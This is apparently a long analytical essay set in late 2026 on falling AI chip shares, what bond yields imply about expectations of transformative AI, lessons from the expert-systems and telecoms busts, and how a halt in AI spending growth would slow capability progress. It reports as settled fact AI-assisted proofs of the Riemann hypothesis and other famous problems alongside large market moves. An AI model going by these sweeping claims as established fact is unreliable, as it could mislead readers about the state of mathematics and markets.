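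This link is stronger than most of the others because the report came out that day, concerned demand for AI, and affected companies with little else in common. AMD fell 8.0% and Broadcom 7.8%, while the S&P 500 fell 1.5%.

Another possible cause was Nvidia's announcement that it would miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly report and expected to file by December 9. A late filing can worry investors, especially during an investigation, but this one was probably not the main cause. The VanEck fund had almost three times as large a share of its money in Nvidia as the iShares fund, yet it fell slightly less, 6.05% against 6.59%.

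Part of the fall may also have been a reaction to the previous day's jump. Over the whole week the index rose 1.9%.

### Differences between chipmakers

Monthly figures are less affected by chance timing than daily ones, and in November they differed widely between companies. Nvidia fell 25.45% and Marvell, which makes networking and other chips for AI data centres, fell 26.21%, while Broadcom fell only 0.55%.

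Broadcom also depends heavily on AI. It supplies chips for the large computing deal between Google and Anthropic, so its shares would suffer if investors expected AI companies to cut their spending sharply. Its shares fell only slightly, which suggests that investors were changing their minds more about which companies would sell the chips than about how many chips customers would buy.

Marvell, however, fell as far as Nvidia, even though it had no leadership crisis and sells to some of the same kinds of customers as Broadcom. Huang's resignation cannot explain Marvell's fall. Marvell was due to publish results on December 1, and investors may have had particular doubts about its products. Without an event study that covers many companies, there is no reliable way to divide November's fall among Nvidia's troubles, the election, interest rates and doubts about AI spending.

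### AI progress in the same weeks

AI systems became more capable while chip shares fell. In October, when the semiconductor index lost 15%, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for a standard logic problem takes exponential time in the worst case. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow 2026) describes the computer-checked proof.

Some of the results came on days when the index moved sharply.

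| Date | Problem settled with AI | Index that day |
|---|---|---|
| November 20 | Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers | −10.7% |
| November 23 | VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem | +14.0% |
| December 2 | Invariant subspace problem, on linear operators in infinite-dimensional space | −2.6% |

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Four days after Anthropic released the proof, the company's shares were trading at about $80, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻. This was slightly below the flotation price, but the shares later recovered.

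Like the mathematics, evidence from more ordinary work suggested that AI was progressing quickly. On November 20, METR (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Chip prices that day gave no indication of this pace.

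The fall in chip shares does not show that investors were irrational. A chipmaker's share price depends on its expected profit, and a proof in pure mathematics brings in very little money directly. The proof is evidence that future models may do valuable work in other fields. But investors already had high expectations by June, when the index had doubled in less than six months, and even fast progress could fall short of them.

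A chipmaker may also get a smaller share of the gains. If better AI raises the chip industry's expected profits by 10%, but competition cuts one company's share of those profits from 80% to 60%, that company's expected profit falls by 17.5%. Ellerbroek's comment about customers switching to AMD or Google describes this possibility, and the gap between Nvidia and Broadcom in November is consistent with it.

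Rapid progress can cause some of the bad news. More powerful AI gives politicians more reason to regulate it, and larger data centres attract more local opposition. If progress makes investors expect limits on construction, it can lower chip prices while raising the value of chips already installed.

Interest rates matter too. On November 12 the yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5.1%, and investors put the chance of a rate rise in December at about 91%, according to Xinhua. Expensive oil and high inflation could explain much of this, but some economists think expectations of very powerful AI would raise interest rates by themselves.

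### Whether bond markets expect transformative AI

Chip share prices reflect the fortunes of particular companies as well as expectations about AI, a problem that bonds avoid. In a 2023 essay, *AGI and the EMH*, and a later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are the best indicator of such expectations. Transformative AI means AI that would speed up economic growth enormously, for example to 30% a year.

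Their argument starts from how people save. Someone who expects to be far richer in 20 years has less reason to save today, and so does someone who expects to be dead. If enough people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract money. A standard equation in economics, with a term added for the risk of extinction, gives the size of the effect:

**r = ρ + x + γ × g**

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, x is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1%, growth is 2%, γ is 1 and nobody expects extinction, the real rate is 3%. If growth rises to 30%, the rate rises to 31%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add five percentage points.

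Investors do not need to be certain for long-term rates to move. Suppose they see a probability p that, before a bond matures in T years, AI will make its final payment almost worthless to them, because they will be either dead or too rich to care. They will then pay only 1 − p of its normal price, which raises its yearly yield by about:

**Extra yield = −ln(1 − p) ÷ T**

| Probability of transformation or extinction | Extra yield, 10-year bond | Extra yield, 30-year bond |
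|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published their essay in January 2023, the real yield on 30-year American bonds was below 2%. From this they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, safe or dangerous, within 30 years. As evidence for this reasoning, they used data from inflation-linked bonds and surveys of expected inflation, and found that long-term real rates are generally higher when people expect faster growth.

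Critics can accept the equation and still doubt the conclusion. Many large bondholders, such as pension funds and central banks, buy bonds for reasons unrelated to their views about AI. Investors who expect transformative AI may have too little money to move such a large market. Betting against bonds is also unattractive if the bet pays off only when everyone is dead or money no longer matters. The usual reply is that an investor can profit earlier, as soon as other people change their minds and bond prices fall.

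A harder problem is that people may not expect to share in the growth. Workers who think AI will take their jobs have a reason to save more, and more saving pushes interest rates down. Rates could then stay low even if everyone expected AI to transform the economy.

Real rates also respond to government borrowing, central banks and the demand for investment. Companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres can push rates up without anyone expecting growth of 30%. These causes are hard to separate in the 5.1% yield of November 2026. If investors expected inflation of 3%, the real yield was about 2.1%. Someone who thinks the normal real yield is 2% would see almost no sign of transformative AI in that, while someone who thinks it is 1% could infer a probability of about 10%.

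Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to get around this problem in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). They used a kind of event study to measure how US bond yields changed around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Government debt and demographics change slowly, so a sudden change in yields after a release is more likely to be due to the release.

Yields fell on average, although under the equation above, growing belief in transformative AI should raise them. The falls were statistically significant, lasted for weeks and were largest for long-term bonds. They occurred in ordinary government bonds, inflation-linked bonds and corporate bonds. Andrews and Farboodi interpret the falls as a sign that investors lowered their forecasts of consumption growth, or became less worried about extinction and less hopeful about extreme abundance. They found little evidence that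 changes in uncertainty about growth were responsible.

The result is hard to interpret because prices respond only to surprises. If investors expected a remarkable model and got a merely good one, yields could fall even though AI had improved. Yields could also fall if a release reassured people who had feared something more dangerous, or made workers more worried about their jobs.

Noise in yields also makes it hard to detect any effect of model releases. If long-term yields usually move by 0.07 percentage points a day, they typically move by about 0.22 points over ten trading days. Averaging 15 separate releases would reduce that to about 0.06 points, but AI companies often release models within days of each other, so the periods overlap and the true uncertainty is larger. Other news can also distort the average. Yields fell steeply in late 2023 as investors began to expect interest rate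 cuts, so any model released in those weeks would seem to have lowered them.

Both studies also predate the mathematical results of late 2026. An investor who dismissed transformative AI in 2023 had much less evidence about it than one who bought a 30-year bond after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

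## What two earlier busts did to research: expert systems and telecoms

Earlier busts give some idea of what a bust would do to AI research, which market prices in 2026 can't show. In the late 1980s investors and governments lost faith in expert systems, programs that imitated human specialists, and AI research became harder to fund for years. Investors lost far more money in the telecoms crash of 2000 to 2002, yet internet use kept growing.

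### What expert systems did

An expert system applied a specialist's knowledge to a narrow problem, such as diagnosing blood infections. The knowledge was stored as if-then rules, and a separate part of the program, the inference engine, drew conclusions from them. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, describes how "knowledge engineers" built these systems. They interviewed experts, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the system made a mistake, they traced the rules that had led to it and asked the expert what to change.

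Firms bought expert systems because human specialists were scarce and expensive. The most famous success was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' orders into working combinations of parts. Its first version had 480 rules. DEC said XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts commercial investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985.

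The systems were expensive to maintain because they could not learn, so someone had to rewrite the rules whenever a product or procedure changed. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Even at $100,000 each, they would have cost only about $6 million a year, so DEC could afford them. Most firms had smaller savings to offset such costs, and a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

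Expert systems were also unreliable on cases their rules did not quite cover, and handled uncertain information badly. Senator adds that they often automated only a small part of a job. If diagnosis takes 10% of a doctor's time, a perfect diagnostic program would let the doctor see at most 11% more patients.

### The collapse of the Lisp machine market

Most AI researchers wrote their programs in a language called Lisp, which ordinary computers of the 1970s ran slowly. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed a computer specially to run Lisp, and some of them left to sell it through two rival companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI). *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) puts the market for such machines at $200 million in 1986. Symbolics had 58% of the market and LMI had 13%.

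General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun soon became good enough to compete. Symbolics still had a much better machine for Lisp programmers, but it cost about twice as much. Sun could also spread the cost of designing each new model over far more customers.

The price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, so the company had to sell three and a half times as many to earn the same revenue. Phillips writes that by 1987 everyone who wanted a Lisp machine already had one. LMI, which had raised $40 million, filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Symbolics lost more than $25 million on sales of $104 million in its 1987 financial year and went bankrupt in 1993.

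Some of this collapse was good for research. The cuts in research funding did more damage than the failure of the hardware companies, because programmers could still run Lisp, now on cheaper computers.

### Cuts to public programmes

Governments had joined the boom out of fear of Japan. In the early 1980s Japan began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan with a budget of about $850 million to build computers that could reason and hold conversations. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had co-founded several expert-systems companies, campaigned for the United States to respond with massive public investment.

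In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for much American military research, began the Strategic Computing Initiative. It cost about $1 billion over the next decade. Britain started the Alvey programme the same year, with £350 million from government and industry.

DARPA had promised Congress direct military uses. Its speech recognition work went well, but other projects disappointed, and at the end of 1987 it abandoned its plan for a self-driving land vehicle. It then shifted its computing research towards faster numerical processing. General federal budget cuts also contributed.

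KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, a hobbyist history, reports that DARPA's funding for expert systems rose from $3.6 million to $5.2 million between 1986 and 1988, then fell 42% to $3 million. If these figures are right, DARPA was still increasing the budget after LMI went bankrupt and didn't cut it until a year or two later.

Japan ended the Fifth Generation project in 1992 without reaching its main goals. The explanations Phillips cites include excessive expectations and unenthusiastic researchers. Alvey did not get a second phase. But in South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

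### Research that shrank and research that continued

People in the field called this period the AI winter. The name was already in use in 1984, when the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott described a worst case in which every start-up failed and researchers renamed their projects to get money.

The field of AI kept growing during the 1970s, which many histories describe as an earlier AI winter, despite funding cuts at a few large laboratories in Britain and the United States. Membership of the main American association for sharing AI researchers' news and abstracts nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978.

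The later winter was more severe. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that grants became harder to get, which left fewer opportunities for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Attendance at AI conferences fell from 1986 until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Universities kept their AI courses, and there is no sign that established professors left in large numbers.

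Research on expert systems shrank most. Senator finds that expert systems disappeared from paper titles at the main American AI conference, although companies kept presenting working systems at a sister conference. Rule-based methods also survived inside databases and business software, usually under other names.

Statistical methods continued because they had other funding. IBM wanted new uses for its large computers, so it paid for research on speech recognition, which it did not call AI. Its researchers trained programs on large collections of text instead of writing grammar rules. By 1984 the programs could transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a computer needed a night to process each sentence. By about 1992 similar methods had become standard in research on analysing sentences.

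Research on neural networks, the basis of today's AI models, had little expert-systems funding to lose because mainstream AI researchers had already rejected the approach. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, used it to train networks to read handwritten digits on examples from the US Postal Service. By 1996 the technology was in commercial machines for reading bank cheques.

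The winter may even have helped these methods, since disappointment with rule-based systems made researchers more open to alternatives. But neural networks remained a small field until the 2010s. More money in the 1990s might have shortened the delay in their success, but it probably wouldn't have eliminated it, because the networks also needed far more data and computing power than anyone had then.

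### The telecoms bust

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid huge amounts of optical fibre because they expected internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. According to the Richmond Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, industry officials said the internet was doubling every 90 days. It was actually doubling about once a year.

| Time elapsed | Traffic if it doubles every 90 days | Traffic if it doubles every year |
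|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 17 times | 2 times |
| 2 years | 280 times | 4 times |
| 3 years | 4,600 times | 8 times |

A company that built for the faster rate would have had almost 600 times the capacity it needed after three years. Demand could therefore double every year and still be far too low to pay for the network.

The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) reports that spending on telecoms equipment grew 17% a year from 1995 to 2000, more than doubling, then fell 24% in 2001. The industry cut tens of thousands of jobs. InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* reports that telecoms companies had $650 billion of debt and had already defaulted on $14 billion of bonds early in the bust. The Nasdaq share index, which includes many technology companies, lost about three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October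 2002.

Estimates of what the networks cost are less reliable. ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* suggests that companies spent as much as $2 trillion on 80 to 90 million miles of fibre. This is probably too high, since TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses* gives $2 trillion as the market value investors lost, and says this was far more than the carriers had spent on laying cable.

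About 95% of the fibre was idle in 2001, according to a Deseret News report at the time, *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a discussion among network engineers, gives a second-hand estimate that only 2.7% was in use by 2002.

Carriers objected that idle strands should not count as supply until someone connected equipment to them. They had a point, because digging the trench is a large part of the cost, so it makes sense to lay spare strands at the same time. But falling prices showed a real glut. The price of a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 conversations fell 85%, from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million in 2001.

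Low prices ruined many sellers and helped their customers. The leftover fibre later carried traffic for Netflix, Zoom and cloud computing, according to TechFinitive. The newsletter Stratechery says the overbuilding of broadband provided infrastructure for the internet's next two decades.

With 5% of the fibre in use and traffic doubling every year, demand would have caught up with supply in just over four years. It took longer, partly because better equipment could send more data through each strand. *The AI Bubble Question*, by the technology research firm Creative Strategies, claims that the fibre was fully used by 2010. That date may be too early, since economists were still writing in 2009 about billions of dollars' worth of unused fibre.

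### Two theories of technology booms

The economist Carlota Perez argues that a crash often comes in the middle of a technological revolution. She divides each revolution into an installation period and a deployment period, each lasting 20 to 30 years (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). During installation, investors fund new companies and infrastructure, often far too much of it, and a bubble forms and bursts. During deployment, businesses and governments adapt to the technology and it spreads through the economy. Perez has applied this pattern to railways, electricity, cars and computing.

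The telecoms bust fits her account well, because it left a network that other companies could use for decades. Expert-systems firms left much less, because their rules applied to one company's products or one kind of decision, and cheaper computers had already overtaken their machines.

The main objection to Perez's theory is that its dates are easy to adjust after the fact. *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble* (Perez, 2009) treats the internet bubble of the 1990s and the credit bubble of the 2000s as a single event in two stages. If two crashes several years apart can count as one turning point, it is hard to say what evidence would contradict the theory.

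The same problem arises with AI. The computing revolution began in the 1970s, so its deployment period should end between the 2010s and the 2030s. If AI belongs to that revolution, the main crash has already happened. If AI is a new revolution that began with the neural-network successes of 2012, the crash should come between 2032 and 2042. The theory is therefore of little help in predicting a bust in 2027.

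Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, offer an explanation that does not require foolish investors. In their model, nobody knows how much a new technology will raise productivity, so people try it on a small scale first. They adopt it throughout the economy only if their estimate of the gain becomes large enough:

**Expected gain ≥ −ln(1 − κ) ÷ A + ½ × (γ − 1) × A × σ²**

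The expected gain is the increase in yearly productivity. κ is the share of existing capital that the switch would use up, γ measures how much people dislike risk, and σ is their uncertainty about the gain. A increases with the number of years left to benefit. If the switch uses up 10% of capital, γ is 4, A is 10 and σ is two percentage points, people adopt the technology once they expect a gain of about 1.7 points a year. If experience halves their uncertainty, an expected gain of 1.2 points is enough.

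Share prices first rise because the technology works better than people expected. But as widespread adoption becomes likely, investors face the risk that the technology's failures will hurt the whole economy. They can no longer avoid this risk by spreading their money across industries, so they demand a higher return.

Good news can then lower a share's price. In the earlier example of a $100 share, if expected growth rises from 7% to 7.5% but the required return also rises, from 10% to 11%, the price falls to about $86.

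Uncertainty can also raise prices early in a boom, as Pástor and Veronesi showed in earlier work. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) gives the example of a share with a $1 dividend and a required return of 10%. If growth is certain to be 5%, the share is worth $20. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average is still 5%, but the share is worth $55.56, because the price rises more steeply at higher growth rates. If investors then learn that growth will be exactly 5%, the price falls by 64%, even though the average forecast has not changed.

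Pástor and Veronesi tested the model on internet shares and American railways. The Nasdaq's beta, or sensitivity to the wider market, rose from 1.0 to 2.0 between 1997 and 2002, as the model predicts. Railway shares fell 58% from June 1853 to October 1857, and other shares fell 34%, while the railway network was expanding rapidly. Under the model, expert systems would be a technology that failed the adoption test, so their makers' shares would have fallen because expected profits fell.

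The model does not explain why companies build too much. In it, people invest only a negligible amount until they have learned enough to decide, whereas telecoms companies laid billions of dollars' worth of fibre before they had customers for it. Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge this gap and accept that irrational behaviour may have contributed to both the overbuilding and the share prices.

Advisor Perspectives expects valuations of AI shares to fall relative to profits as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. Chip shares fell in 2026 while AI was improving quickly, which is consistent with this prediction but also with the other explanations. A sustained rise in the beta of AI shares would be better evidence for the model.

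### How far the comparisons apply to AI

AI resembles telecoms in that demand is growing quickly and companies are building for even more. The main difference is that fibre can last for decades, while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years. If demand for AI took four years to catch up, as the simple calculation suggests for fibre, a chip with a five-year useful life would be through most of it before customers needed the chip.

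Buildings and power connections would still be useful, but they account for only about a third of what the large cloud companies spend. After a crash, buyers would get cheap computing for a few years, and then someone would have to pay for new chips. The glut would probably be smaller than the fibre glut, because customers were using nearly all the available capacity in late 2026.

AI in 2026 is in much better technical shape than expert systems were. Specialists had to do more work to add knowledge to an expert system, whereas current models learn from data and have kept improving as companies use more computing power and better methods.

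The hardware business is also stronger now. Mass-market computers overtook Lisp machines, which small firms sold mainly to research laboratories. AI chips are a mass-market product from some of the world's richest companies. Senator cites an estimate of $252 billion for corporate AI investment in 2024. Adjusted for inflation, that is more than 80 times the rough figure for 1985.

Senator expects the AI boom to deflate slowly and large language models to become one tool among many. He wrote soon after GPT-5's release in 2025, before AI systems solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics, so his doubts about how far the technology can go now look weaker. He makes a stronger point about customers. XCON saved DEC money, but the market still collapsed because most other firms could not use such systems profitably. AI companies could face a milder version of this problem if businesses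 remain slow to turn better models into higher profits.

AI research may also have fewer alternatives to fall back on. Senator counted one paper with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title at the main American AI conference in 2022, and 264 in 2025. The researchers who kept neural networks going through the 1990s needed little money by today's standards, and IBM and Bell Labs paid for some of the work with money from their other businesses. After a crash in 2027, universities could still support small experiments, but they could not replace the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

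## How far a halt in spending growth would slow AI progress

A fall in AI share prices slows research only if companies then buy less computing power than they had planned. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet kept raising their capital spending through the DeepSeek scare and the 2026 fall in chip shares.

Share prices matter most to companies that need to raise money, such as OpenAI. If a company's share price falls 40%, selling the same number of new shares raises 40% less.

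A long slump could still stop budgets from growing. If AI companies held their spending on computing at its current level, AI would keep improving, because chips get cheaper and researchers find better methods. The size of the slowdown would depend on how much of the present pace comes from growing budgets.

### What makes effective compute grow

Effective compute is the amount of computing used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in software. If a new method can train an equally capable model on a third of the chips, the same number of chips provides three times the effective compute.

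Its growth is the product of three yearly factors: spending on training (S), computing power per dollar (H), and the efficiency of algorithms and training data (A). Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes the contributions easy to compare:

**Growth of effective compute = ln S + ln H + ln A**

Suppose that each year spending grows by a factor of 2.7, hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 and software improves by a factor of 3. In natural logarithms, these contribute 1.0, 0.3 and 1.1 to annual growth, or about 2.4 in total. If spending stopped growing, the total would fall to about 1.4, or 59% of the earlier pace.

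Recent estimates are higher. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Multiplying the two implies that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's direct estimate of fivefold annual growth for frontier language models since 2020.

Part of this growth may end even without a slump. In an earlier breakdown, Epoch AI found that each year chips became 1.41 times as fast, companies used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. If runs kept lengthening at that rate, a three-month run would become a year-long run in a little over three years, and few companies would want to wait that long for a model.

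Software progress is much harder to measure. Companies seldom publish how much compute they used, so researchers have few models to compare. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that software improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that three well-known estimates all put the improvement at 3 to 4 times a year. Ho's figure is higher partly because he tries to include post-training, the later stage in which companies teach a model to reason and carry out tasks.

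### From effective compute to time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. METR gives agents software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. Agents usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits a curve to the results, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

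The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimates that horizons double every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

If every doubling of the horizon takes the same percentage increase in effective compute, then:

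**New doubling time = 3.6 months × old growth ÷ new growth**

With the illustrative inputs, the doubling time lengthens from 3.6 to about 6 months. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for spending and hardware, and varies the rate of software progress across Ho's range. The last column starts from a 27-hour horizon and counts a month as 167 working hours.

| Yearly software gain | Doubling time after a halt | Time to reach a one-month horizon |
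|---|---|---|
| No halt | 3.6 months | 9 months |
| 50 times | 4.6 months | 12 months |
| 10 times | 5.3 months | 14 months |
| 3 times | 6.6 months | 17 months |
| 2 times | 7.7 months | 20 months |

The faster software improves, the less a halt matters, because spending accounts for a smaller share of total progress. On these assumptions, a halt would delay one-month horizons by three to eleven months.

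The result depends less on how fast spending was growing before the halt. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that total spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. With software improving tenfold a year, the doubling time after a halt is 5.4 months at Anthropic's rate of spending growth and 5.1 months at OpenAI's.

The 3.6-month figure is uncertain, though probably not by much for tasks of this kind. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times and for people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

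Equal multiples of the time horizon are not always equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above half an hour, equal multiples were close to equal steps in difficulty, so the unevenness is a bigger problem for the early trend than for a forecast that starts at 27 hours.

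A more serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. If horizons on messier work double every six months, a halt in spending growth would lengthen the doubling time to about nine months, assuming software improves tenfold a year.

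### Whether software improves without more computing

The table assumes that software would improve just as fast after a halt. Early research usually assumed this too. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) studied hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold in total. In the paper's main model, software improves simply as time passes. The paper also tested versions in which newer methods become more useful at larger scale, but the effect looked negligible.

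Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached a different conclusion by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Together, the tested innovations made training only 7.9 times more efficient, far short of 22,000 times.

They then trained models of different sizes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They calculated that at the scale of 2023's models, switching from LSTMs to Transformers would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and training data would cut it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain in efficiency they could reconstruct.

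In this account, much of what looked like a series of new inventions was really two inventions that became more valuable as companies bought more chips. If compute stopped growing, those gains would stop too. Researchers might also miss new methods that look unimpressive in small experiments, because nobody could afford to try them at full scale.

The evidence has a large gap. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for 2023 come from experiments that used at least 10,000 times less compute than the models in question. The researchers did not experiment with training data, which Ho thinks is one of the main sources of progress, and they left out post-training. Even so, Ho now thinks scale played an important part, contrary to his earlier paper.

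*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of the idea:

**Capability = min(A, T) × T**

Here T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute. If so, they might look for different methods once budgets stopped growing, and software progress would slow less than the formula implies.

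Better training data also costs money. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on it, including on practice environments where models learn by trial and error. A freeze that covered these budgets would slow software progress even if developing better algorithms needed no extra chips.

### A forecast in which progress follows compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen if algorithmic progress depended entirely on compute for experiments. They assume that new ideas get harder to find, so a fixed amount of experimental compute produces smaller and smaller percentage gains:

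**Yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

E is experimental compute, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. After a while, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute grow together, everything on the right-hand side of the effective compute calculation depends on compute, and the result is very simple:

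**Growth of time horizon = c × growth of compute**

The constant c comes from past data. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon.

A halt would slow progress much more in this model. With Epoch AI's figures, compute growth would fall from 1.65 to 0.40 on the logarithmic scale, leaving only the gain from cheaper hardware. The doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 15, and one-month horizons would take more than three years to arrive instead of nine months. Progress would slow gradually, as the benefits of earlier growth in experiments wore off.

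Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each family comes in several sizes with nearly identical training methods, so differences within a family mostly reflect compute. Horizons rose fairly regularly with compute over about four orders of magnitude of compute, almost tripling with each tenfold increase. The gains seemed to level off somewhat at the highest levels of compute, and the researchers call the evidence limited.

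They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The model projected one-month horizons at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. When the researchers assumed diminishing returns to compute, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

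The forecast's dates are already outdated because it assumes that horizons double every seven months, as they did up to 2025. They now double almost twice as fast. The faster pace is also evidence against the model itself. If horizon growth strictly tracked compute growth, compute would have to be growing more than twentyfold a year to explain the new pace, but Epoch AI still estimates fivefold growth.

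Something other than compute has therefore sped up. If a tenfold increase in effective compute still triples the horizon, software must be improving about 30-fold a year to produce a doubling time of 3.6 months. A halt in spending growth would then lengthen the doubling time only to about 4.8 months. But some of the recent gain may have come from applying reinforcement learning to programming and mathematics on a large scale for the first time, and companies may not be able to repeat that gain.

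The most likely result lies between the extremes of about 5 and 15 months. The recent acceleration is a good reason to expect a figure closer to 5 at first, but the lack of large experiments would probably matter more the longer the halt lasted.

### AI as a researcher

AI is doing a growing share of AI research, which could make progress less dependent on budgets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

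Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the result rules out the strongest claims that compute is a bottleneck. Progress is about twice as fast, although compute growth has not accelerated while research labour has increased quickly. He still thinks it plausible that a shortage of compute will limit progress later, especially if many algorithms only become useful at larger scale.

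In another version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, labour makes up about two-thirds of research input and compute for experiments makes up the rest. If research staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's staff has, a halt would then lengthen the doubling time to about 11 months instead of 15. If AI made research labour grow tenfold a year, both before and after the halt, the doubling time would lengthen to only about 6.6 months.

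Extra AI researchers may be less useful than that suggests. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that progress may be limited by how well millions of virtual researchers can divide their work and combine the results. Running them would also take chips that could otherwise be used for training and experiments.

### What would soften or deepen a halt

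If buyers held their yearly spending on AI chips constant, the number of chips in use would still grow, because last year's chips keep working. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Suppose that each chip lasts five years and spending then stops growing. Total capacity, which had been growing 150% a year, would still grow 89% in the first year, 69% in the second and 60% in the third, because buyers would keep adding better chips while most of the existing ones were too new to retire. A company that owns its chips would therefore have some time before the halt took full effect.

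Companies could also find compute elsewhere, though most of these gains would come only once. The table compares some illustrative changes with the normal growth in spending of 3.5 times a year.

| Change | Effect on compute for research | Equivalent in spending growth |
|---|---|---|
| Failed firms' chips push rents down 30% | +43% | 3 months gained |
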